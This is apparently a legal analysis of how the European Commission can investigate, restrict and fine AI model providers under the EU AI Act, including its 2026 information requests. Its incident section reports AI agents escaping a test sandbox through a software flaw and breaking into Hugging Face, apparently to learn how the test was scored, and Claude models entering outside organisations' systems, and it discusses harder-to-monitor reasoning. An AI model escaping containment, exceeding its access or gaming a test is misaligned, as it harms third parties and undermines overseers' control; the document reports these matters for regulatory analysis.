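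The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites heise online. The Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this in September but would not give details. These environments would let it use some of the deeper forms of access with less risk of a leak.

In January 2027, the AI Office will hold an online workshop on "embedded evaluations". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as assessments by qualified outsiders who get "employee-like access" to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The office wants to know, for example:

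- who should grade the evaluators, and whether the office itself could do so
- whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally
- what they should be able to publish, and when a company may delay or redact it
- whether evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period, so that they don't become too close to the company.

Evaluators embedded among a company's staff could fill some of the gaps in the Commission's powers by talking to employees and watching a model develop over months, instead of testing it for a fixed period. But Article 92 doesn't clearly allow this, so the Commission would probably need the company's agreement.

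## What can the Commission order or fine, and how can a developer defend itself?

Once the Commission has information about a model, it can use Article 93 of the AI Act to require the provider to act, Article 101 to fine the provider, or both. Its implementing regulation also allows urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market before the Commission has proved an infringement, though the industry disputes that power. In every case, the provider has a right to be heard and can go to the EU courts.

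### Three kinds of measure

Under Article 93(1), the European Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- (a) steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- (b) steps to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level, if a model evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- (c) restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Point (a) is mostly about documents. For example, the Commission could tell a provider to complete its technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. Point (b) covers the model and how the company runs it, so the Commission could ask for a stronger misuse filter. Point (c) works best for models that the company hosts itself. Tern could stop serving its model through its API within minutes, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

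A provider that fails to comply with these measures risks a fine, even though the Commission only "requests" them. The Commission must show that the provider was at fault before it imposes a fine, but not before it requests a measure.

The provider can normally respond before the Commission imposes a measure. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on checking products. The Commission must therefore give the exact grounds for a measure, explain how the provider can challenge it and allow at least 10 working days for a response. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

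### The gap around Article 55

Point (a) covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can therefore order Tern to finish its documentation, but it apparently cannot use point (a) to make Tern test for a systemic risk or protect its weights, although the Act requires both.

The omission of Article 55 from the list may be a drafting error. Under Recital 164, the AI Office should be able to take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether model providers comply with their duties, with no exception for Article 55. But a recital cannot add an article to the list, and a court may be reluctant to read Article 55 into it when a company can be fined for ignoring the request.

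Article 53 helps a little because it requires the technical documentation to describe how the provider tested the model and what it found. The Commission could therefore order Tern to document its hacking tests properly. But if Tern had never run a suitable test, it could comply by recording that fact.

To make Tern change how it handles a systemic risk, the Commission would normally have to use point (b), which requires an evaluation. Suppose that after the theft of its weights, Tern had left the new copies on an equally exposed server, where a thief might need only a few hours to take them. Under Article 92, the AI Office would have to consult the AI Board, and the Commission would then have to demand access, carry out the evaluation and establish a serious concern. Even if the Board took one week, Tern gave access a week later, the tests took three weeks and the write-up took one, the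 process would last eight weeks, including Tern's 10 working days to respond.

A regulator in a hurry would probably try something else. It could ask Tern to fix the server voluntarily or to offer binding commitments, which under the Act's wording do not depend on an evaluation. It could also threaten to fine Tern for breaching Article 55, but a fine comes at the end of proceedings and would not require Tern to make any particular change.

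Point (c) might be quicker, since it sets no conditions of its own. Read literally, the rules would let the Commission withdraw Tern's model from the market without testing it, but would require a test before the Commission could ask for a better filter. A court would probably be wary of that result. Tern could argue that withdrawal is not "necessary" if better security would solve the problem, and the Commission would have to reply that it could not yet order better security. The Commission might do better to restrict the model only until Tern has secured the weights. This would formally be a restriction under point (c), but it would give Tern a strong reason to fix the server at once.

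### Interim measures

The Commission's other quick option is Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. It allows the European Commission to order interim measures by decision, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The conditions are:

- the Commission has not yet opened proceedings
- the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects
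- there is a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

Tern's incident report and a few security logs might be enough for such a finding. The Commission would not have to evaluate the model first, and it could find an infringement of any part of the Act, including Article 55.

The Commission's power to restrict models under Article 93 began on 2 August, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The implementing regulation entered into force later, on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

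The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported interim measures when the Commission consulted on its draft. Uuk (2026) argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that these measures follow from the precautionary principle in EU law, because a faulty model can quickly affect every product built on it. But he objected that the Commission can order them only before it opens proceedings. He called this "an arbitrary constraint" because investigations of complex models take time, and the danger may become clear only halfway through.

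Once the Commission opens proceedings against a company, it can no longer use Article 5(3) for the conduct in question and has to rely on Article 93. The Commission kept this constraint, which gives it a reason to delay opening proceedings. Bloomberg reported in December that it planned to open them against Anthropic and OpenAI.

Uuk also wanted the text to confirm that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. The final version doesn't say so expressly, but it probably allows this, because the Act defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use. A company that offers a model through an API continues to do that after the model's release.

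### Can an implementing regulation create this power?

The AI Act does not mention interim measures against model providers. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, argued in April that the Act and the product law grant such powers only for AI systems, and that the Commission cannot extend them through an implementing regulation. EU law supports the general point about implementing acts, which may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. CCIA Europe also warned that an order against one model could disrupt many products built on it, and that such orders could be unworkable for open-source models.

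The best reply comes from a competition dispute between the camera maker Hasselblad and Camera Care, a Belfast dealer. In 1979, Camera Care complained to the Commission that Hasselblad had cut off its supplies, and asked the Commission to order Hasselblad to resume them during the investigation. The Commission answered that it had no legal basis for this, because the competition regulation then in force provided only for final decisions. Hasselblad agreed, and argued that only an express provision could give the Commission the power to order interim measures.

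The Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). It held that the power to order companies to end an infringement included the power to take interim measures "indispensable" to making the Commission's final decision effective. Otherwise, a company could cause irreparable damage during the investigation.

The same reasoning could apply to AI models. The Commission can withdraw a model under Article 93(1)(c), but withdrawal cannot undo the harm if the model has already helped someone attack a hospital. On this view, the Act already implies a power to act early, and Article 5(3) only sets out how the Commission will use it.

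CCIA Europe would have good counterarguments. In the decades since the Camera Care case, EU legislators have written interim measures into several laws, including the Digital Services Act and the regulation that now governs competition cases. They did not do so for model providers in the AI Act, which suggests a deliberate choice. The implementing regulation also cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6), on evaluations and fines, as its legal basis, but not Article 93. A fine does not lose its effect if the model stays on sale while the Commission investigates. None of the implementing regulation's recitals explains where the power to order interim measures comes from.

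A court's ruling may depend on what the Commission orders. If the Commission told Tern to retrain its model or install a new filter, it would be avoiding the evaluation that Article 93(1)(b) requires, and CCIA Europe's argument would be hard to rebut. An order that keeps the model off the market is easier to defend, because Article 93(1)(c) requires no evaluation. The Commission could also protect itself by citing both provisions in its decision.

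CCIA Europe's second complaint, that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard, is weaker. It asked the Commission to add the rights in Article 18 of the product law, but Article 94 of the AI Act already gives model providers those rights, even though Article 5(3) doesn't repeat them. In an urgent case, however, the hearing may come after the order.

The association also asked for a requirement to show evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, which the Commission did not add. The Camera Care case helps the industry here, because the judges allowed interim measures only if they were urgent, temporary and limited to what the situation required, and only to prevent serious and irreparable damage or a situation "intolerable for the public interest". Article 5(3) requires only a risk of "serious damage" and sets no time limit. If the Commission relies on the case for its power, it will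 presumably have to accept the judges' conditions too.

Past practice suggests that such orders will be rare. Vesterdorf (2019), a former president of the EU's General Court, observed in *Revival of Commission Interim Measures?* that the Commission had not ordered interim measures in a competition case since 2001. The month the paper was published, the Commission ordered them against the chipmaker Broadcom.

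### Grounds for a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to answer a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The first ground includes Article 55, so the Commission can fine a developer for breaching the systemic-risk duties even where it cannot order compliance under Article 93(1)(a). But it must prove intent or negligence. If an intruder used a flaw that no reasonable security team could have known about, Tern might have a good defence. That defence would be much weaker if Tern had ignored a warning from its own engineers.

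The regulation doesn't list interim measures among the grounds for a fine. A provider that ignored an order under Article 5(3) might therefore argue that it can be fined only for the original infringement, not for disobeying the order.

### How high a fine can go

The ceiling is the higher of two figures:

maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
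|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | 5% |
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |

The maximum fine is the same for every developer with a turnover below €500 million, so it is a larger share of a smaller developer's turnover. The Act's general penalty rules, which apply mostly to AI systems, use the lower of the two figures for small companies and start-ups, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains, but Article 101 has no such rule. Fines must still be proportionate, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so it could hardly justify fining a start-up more than its annual turnover.

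Article 101 refers to turnover in "the preceding financial year" without specifying what the year precedes. In competition cases, it is the year before the Commission's decision. If the same applies here, a fast-growing company has a reason to want a quick decision. If Tern's turnover rose from €2 billion to €8 billion while the Commission investigated, its maximum fine would rise from €60 million to €240 million.

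It is also unclear whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group. Competition fines are usually based on the whole group's turnover, but Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers". For a laboratory with €300 million in sales and a parent company with €100 billion, the maximum fine could be either €15 million or €3 billion.

### Is there a lower ceiling for withholding information?

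Under Article 101, a provider that fails to comply with a request for information or denies access for an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same maximum as for the other failures the article lists. The Commission's summary of the article also gives only that maximum. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these two failures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the text of the article does not support this.

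The lower figures probably come from Article 99's general penalties for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Digital Services Act and the EU competition rules may have added to the confusion, since both cap fines for misleading answers at 1% of turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for withholding a document, compared with €200 million under Christoph's figures.

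However high the ceiling, a single fine may not persuade a company to hand over the document. Other laws allow "periodic penalty payments", which grow for as long as the company refuses. Under the Digital Services Act, they can reach 5% of average daily turnover. For the same company, this would be

€20 billion ÷ 365 × 5% = about €2.7 million a day

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it describes how the Commission sets their amount, but never gives the Commission the power to impose them. Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out the grounds, procedure or maximum for these payments, and asked the Commission to add them. The final regulation's time limits cover the payments, but it still lacks those rules. A company could argue convincingly that it cannot be made to pay a penalty that no law defines. The Commission would then have to threaten a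 second fine instead.

### From opening to preliminary findings

The Commission must open proceedings before it can fine a company, but it can do much of the investigation beforehand. Opening proceedings doesn't establish that the company has done anything wrong. The implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to announce the decision to open them, and sets no deadline for the rest of the case.

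If the Commission still believes it should fine the company, it must send the company its preliminary findings. These should explain what the company did and which rules it broke, so that it can answer before the Commission decides. If the Commission later finds a different infringement, it should send new findings, because the company has had no chance to respond to that accusation.

### Access to the evidence

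The company can ask to see the Commission's file once it has the preliminary findings. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. The complete file normally goes only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not share its contents, even with the company that pays them.

Suppose a competitor has told the Commission that Tern's security was well below the industry standard, and has attached a description of its own security. Tern sees a version with the technical details removed. Tern's outside experts can read those details and judge whether the comparison is fair, but they cannot ask Tern's engineers about them. The experts have one week to request a version that Tern may see, and they must show that this version is indispensable to Tern's defence.

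If one of the experts takes a job with Tern or a competitor within three years after the investigation, both the expert and Tern must tell the Commission. The expert must also give assurances that they no longer have access to the confidential documents.

Under this system, the defence cannot see the internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel, though the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. In exceptional cases, the Commission can also withhold a document from the outside experts if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence. To avoid delay, the Commission may give access to redacted documents instead of the full file.

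CCIA Europe thought the draft allowed too much access and wanted to limit it to people who need to know. Its members could want broad access if they were defendants, but a developer's documents may also end up in the file of a case against its competitor, and then it has good reason to want them kept secret.

### Protecting business secrets

A company that sends the Commission documents may have to mark the secrets in them, justify each claim and provide a redacted version. If it misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the documents as containing no secrets. The Commission may disclose even secret information if there is an overriding interest. It must first warn the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before it discloses anything. CCIA Europe asked for extensions when many documents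 are in dispute, but the article on secrets does not provide for any.

A company that volunteers documents for use in proceedings agrees that the Commission may show them to the defence under the rules on file access. It is unclear whether this applies to documents handed over in informal talks before anyone was thinking of proceedings, so a cautious company would mark its secrets as confidential from the first meeting.

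Complainants may worry more about having their names disclosed than about trade secrets. A supplier could retaliate against them by raising prices or cutting off access to the model, so Uuk recommended that the regulation make confidentiality the default. The Commission promises confidentiality in its complaints channel. The final regulation protects "other confidential information" but doesn't mention complainants' names.

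### The company's reply

The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission can set a longer period from the start, or extend it if the company gives good reasons before the deadline. It may ignore anything that arrives late. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that the draft had set a minimum of 14 days. CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

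Three weeks is a short time to answer a technical case, especially as Tern cannot see the file beforehand. If its outside experts receive the full file a week after the findings, they have only two weeks to study it and help write the reply. Tern should therefore name its experts and ask for access on the first day.

The limit of 50 pages is less severe than it sounds. Each page may contain up to 4,700 characters, so the reply can have

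50 × 4,700 = 235,000 characters

which is roughly 35,000 to 40,000 words. Annexes do not count if they only provide evidence and are of reasonable length. CCIA Europe asked for exceptions to the limit in complex cases, but the final text contains none.

The reply must be in an official EU language and must be correct, complete and not misleading. The regulation mentions only written observations, whereas companies in competition cases can also ask for an oral hearing. Tern could offer to demonstrate its security to the AI Office, but it has no clear right to do so.

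### Closing and reopening a case

If the Commission concludes that it has no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the measures the Commission requested have not worked, or if a new capability, perhaps after an update, has significantly changed the model's systemic risks.

The draft allowed the Commission to reopen a case "at any time". CCIA Europe objected that companies would never have certainty, and proposed allowing it only when there was significant new evidence. The Commission deleted that phrase, but this probably changed little, because the remaining grounds for reopening a case are only examples. The time limit for fines gives companies more protection than the deletion does.

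The public may not learn how a case ends. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the AI Board about fines "as appropriate", but neither the Act's rules on these fines nor the implementing regulation requires it to publish its decisions or the results of its evaluations. Uuk asked for published summaries and a way for researchers and civil society to submit evidence. The final regulation includes neither, though the Commission could still choose to publish.

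### Going to court

A company has two months to challenge a fine before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them.

Their power over measures is narrower. If Tern contests an order to withdraw its model, the court can annul the order but cannot replace it with a milder one. Article 93 calls such an order a "request", and the Commission might argue that a request is not a decision a company can challenge. That argument would probably fail, since ignoring the request can lead to a fine. Tern should still challenge the request within the two months, because it may not be able to do so later, when the Commission tries to fine it for not complying.

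A company could use the same kind of case to test the Commission's power to order interim measures. The deadline for a direct challenge to the implementing regulation passed in October 2026, but a company that receives an order under Article 5(3) can still argue that the provision is invalid.

Bringing a case does not suspend the order. Tern would have to ask the court for a suspension and show that the matter is urgent, that its arguments are serious and that its interests outweigh the risk to the public. Without a suspension, its model would stay off the market during a case that could last years, and Tern might win only after customers had moved to newer models.

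## How has the Commission used its powers since August 2026?

In the first four months of enforcement, the Commission appears to have used only one of its powers over model providers, the power to request information. It sent a first round of requests in late August and later sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers. By 4 December, it was reportedly planning to open proceedings against both companies, but it had confirmed only the requests.

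### The August requests

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the Commission's first requests for information to 24 August, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received requests, and 29 August was a Saturday. Mätzler also quotes the letters' title, "Simple request for information", so he has presumably seen one. The Commission may have sent some letters later that week, which would explain Mondaq's date. Although the letters were titled as simple requests, the companies probably had to answer them.

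Mondaq describes one set of questions about safety and another about copyright. The safety questions went to developers of advanced models and covered:

- the security of the models against physical, human and AI-related risks
- tests by independent outsiders
- how the companies monitor their models after release.

The three kinds of security risk could include a burglary at a data centre, an employee copying the weights, and a model escaping its test environment. Mätzler gives a similar account, reporting that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

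Signatories of the Code of Practice already cover much of this in their Model Reports. The AI Office may have wanted more detail from them, or the same information from companies that haven't signed.

The Commission sent the copyright questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal compliance talks. It asked them for the summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law. Copyright holders need the summaries to find out whether a company may have trained a model on their work. Some of the companies may not have had to comply yet, because the deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 is August 2027.

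The total number of companies that received requests is unclear. Mondaq's figure of more than 30 covers only the copyright questions, so developers who received safety questions would be additional. But dpa (2026), the German news agency, gives the same figure for all the copyright and security requests that the Commission had confirmed. If Mondaq is right, more companies had stayed out of the informal talks than had signed the Code, which had 21 signatories in September.

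The copyright requests fit the Commission's stated preference for talks, because it sent them to companies that had not been talking to it. The safety requests fit less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic each received one after months of contact with the Commission.

In October, the Commission said several providers had already complied with its requests, according to an AFP report on Boursorama, *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* It did not name them.

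### The incidents

By the time the letters went out, both companies had admitted that their models had attacked real organisations during tests.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on a French technology site, reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software to reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. METR, which investigated separately, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

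Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own tests and found that three versions of Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. One was Mythos 5, which ENISA later received. According to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the tests with Anthropic. The models should have been working in a simulation but had a real internet connection. KultureGeek adds that the models used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic said that Claude had neither escaped from its test environment nor deliberately tried to.

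The two companies therefore had different things to fix. OpenAI's models got through a barrier, so the company needed stronger isolation and a faster way to notice an escape. Anthropic had no barrier in place, and a better-built test environment would not have helped unless someone checked whether it was connected to the internet. That check depended on both Anthropic and an outside company.

Anthropic also found the intrusions by reviewing old tests, some of them from April. The reporting deadlines start only once an incident is discovered, so a developer that doesn't examine its test records could have a serious incident and never owe the AI Office a report.

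In a speech on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also mentioned similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. No report suggests that the Commission is planning proceedings against any of them.

### What the companies volunteered

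The Commission first dealt with the incidents informally. On 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, officials told reporters that both companies had informed them of the incidents before they became public. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes one official saying that the companies would provide more information and the Commission would see "if we need to follow up more formally".

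In OpenAI's case, the official can only have meant that the company told the Commission before OpenAI's role became public, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack itself on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. It is also unclear whether either company filed a serious incident report under the Act or only briefed the Commission.

Both companies then gave the Commission documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), does not mention what was missing. The Commission does not seem to have confirmed this part of the story on the record.

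If the account is accurate, the Commission got early warning and some documents through informal contact, but not everything it wanted to know. The companies may have been hiding something, but they may also have still been investigating, or have provided documents that didn't address the AI Office's questions. Even if the documents were good, the office had a reason to ask formally, since the Commission can more easily defend a fine for a misleading answer if it made a formal request.

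Virkkunen has confirmed that both companies received requests. She named them in an interview that dpa reported on 9 October, but not in her speech in Dublin on 14 October (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

In the same interview, Virkkunen suggested that companies' warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing. But she said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also saw a clear danger that competition would lead some companies to release products without enough testing.

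### One request or several?

The Commission probably wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic twice each, although the press reported requests to them in August, October and November.

Virkkunen's remarks in October seem to be about the August letters. She told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered three topics, the first being security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin, she listed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Mondaq gives the same subjects for the safety questions in August. The main new information in October was who had received the requests.

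The other letter was about the incidents. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say that the Commission contacted both companies in October to ask for more details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Rapporteur, a news outlet, reported that the Commission had asked both companies for "additional information", according to Uuk's summary of the article on 24 November. In the article, a Commission spokesperson said that one question was where the EU had been affected, so Bloomberg and Rapporteur are probably describing the same letter.

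KultureGeek supports this count, reporting that the Commission had sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November. It is a minor outlet, and no other seems to have reported these details, but they fit the rest of the evidence.

| | August request | Later request |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Probably 24 August | October, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| Recipients | Developers of advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |
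| Subject | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring | The incidents and what the companies changed afterwards |
| What the Commission has confirmed | The subjects and the two companies' names | The questions, but apparently not the date |

The date of the later request is the least certain detail. Bloomberg's sources could have meant the August letters, which the press linked to the two companies only in October. In that case, there would still have been two requests, but the additional questions would have gone out in November and the companies would have had less than four weeks to answer them.

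It is less clear which letter Euronews meant. Its article links the requests to the two incidents, which suggests the later letter, but quotes Virkkunen's description of the earlier letter. So the AI Office may have found the companies' documents insufficient in August, within weeks of the first briefings, or only in October.

### The questions about the incidents

According to the spokesperson's description in Uuk's summary, the Commission wanted to know:

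- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest.

The question about numbers suggests that the Commission was not sure it had heard about every incident. On 9 October, the scientific panel that advises the Commission held a special meeting about models getting out of control, which the Commission mentions on its page about the panel. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article, the experts warned that many incidents may go unreported. They also thought that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

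An effect in the EU is easier to establish for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the attack had affected customers in the EU. Anthropic has not named the three organisations its models entered. Whether there was an effect in the EU could decide how far the Commission can use its powers, because its case depends on one and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

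The companies can use the question about changes in practice to show that they have learned from the incidents. For example, OpenAI might describe a new alarm that stops a test when a model reaches the internet, and Anthropic might explain how it now checks its partners' test environments. Such changes could persuade the Commission that it doesn't need to order measures, but the Commission could also use them to argue that the companies should have taken these precautions earlier.

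The question about monitoring covers more than the two incidents. Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If a new model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, its developer may not notice a planned attack until it has begun. The developer would then have to rely more on isolating the model, and both incidents showed that isolation can fail.

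The panel had discussed the same subject on 9 October, along with "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The meeting may have influenced the Commission's questions, if the later request went out after it. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office sent its requests on the panel's advice. Advice given at this meeting cannot have prompted the August letters, because Virkkunen told the panel there that the first requests had already gone out. The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert about either company.

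### The reported plan for proceedings

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. Its sources asked not to be named because the information was confidential.

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This neither confirms nor denies the plan to open proceedings. The Commission may well have intended to open them while it was still reading the replies, and it could still have changed its mind after reading them.

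A request for information does not open proceedings, but some headlines overstated what the Commission had done. In October, Punto Informatico reported that the Commission had opened an investigation into the two companies, which was true only in the loose sense that the AI Office was asking questions.

If KultureGeek has the right date for the replies, the Commission received them only ten days before Bloomberg published its report. The Commission has not given any reasons. Its officials may have found something worrying in the replies, or they may have already decided that the incidents were serious enough for proceedings. In the second case, the replies would mainly help them choose which duties to focus on.

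Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In a case on those grounds, the Commission would examine what the companies did before the attacks, such as whether OpenAI had considered that its models might find an unknown flaw in its own software. Anthropic might have to explain why nobody had checked the internet connection. A company could lose such a case even if it reported the incident promptly and cooperated fully afterwards.

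The Commission was under pressure both to go further and to hold back. According to Uuk's newsletter, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with stronger steps where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU should be able to verify what companies declare, including their compute use and test results. Bloomberg noted that proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

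The Commission could open proceedings without first testing a model. To test one, it would have to consult the AI Board, which last met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March. The Act does not require the consultation to take place at a regular meeting, so the Commission could presumably act sooner.

By 4 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings. It does not have to publish a decision to open proceedings, so the first news of them could come from the companies or from another leak.

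## Does the AI Act apply to a model still being tested inside the company?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so any case against the companies may depend on whether the AI Act covers testing. The Act very probably covers tests of a model that the company already sells in the EU. Its text supports arguments both for and against covering tests of an unreleased model, and no court has ruled on the question.

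### The argument that testing is exempt

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". A developer that tests a model's hacking ability on its own servers isn't obviously supplying the model to anyone.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the provisions that each side can use. Three of them favour the companies:

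- Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".
- Article 2(6) exempts models that a company has built and deployed for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

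Recital 97 adds that providers' duties "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests. Küsters also concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank cep, that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of Article 2(8).

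The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only activity "prior to" release, so it gives little help to a company testing a model already on the market. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions", and a model that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, says it is unclear how this exclusion applies when a model escapes its test environment. The Act's definition of such testing favours the companies. It refers to "temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose" and to gathering data outside the laboratory, but it doesn't mention models, and a company whose model breaks out did not intend to run such a test. Anthropic's tests come closer to the definition because they had a real internet connection from the start, but Anthropic believed it was running a simulation.

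Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, argues from the law's purpose instead. He told MLex that nobody can read the Act as "creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. A court would take that argument seriously but would still need a provision that imposes a duty.

### The argument from the model's life cycle

Article 55(1)(b) is the provision most likely to cover a model still being tested inside the company. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would add little if the duty covered only what happens after release. Under Recital 114, providers should also evaluate their models, "in particular prior to" first placing them on the market, and take appropriate measures over a model's whole life cycle.

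In its guidelines, the Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run", as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Virkkunen made the same point in October while defending the Act's ability to keep up with the technology, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

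The notification rules support this argument, because a company may have to notify the Commission of a model months before the model can be tested or released. The Code of Practice also supports it, because, as Pistillo notes, signatories promise to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to "only proceed with the development" of a model if those risks are acceptable.

The guidelines are non-binding and the Code is voluntary, so neither can extend the Act. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models, and Article 3(63) seems to exclude a research model from that category until its release.

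One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as covering development, but only for models that the company eventually releases. Suppose Tern, the fictional developer from earlier, trains a model in March, the model breaks out of a test in June, and Tern releases it in the EU in September. Tern can claim the exemption in June, but by September it must have assessed the model's systemic risks, including those that arose during development. It could hardly do that properly without considering the escape.

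This reading has the awkward consequence that if the escape frightens Tern into abandoning the model, most of the duties never arise, and the Commission may have no case over the more dangerous model. The reading also doesn't fit the notification duty, which is due before release whatever happens later. Tern could answer that notification is a special rule, and that legislators said so clearly when they wanted a duty to begin early.

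### What the Commission thinks

The Commission has given two different answers. In September, it told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement" and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

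In October, a Commission official who asked not to be named told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

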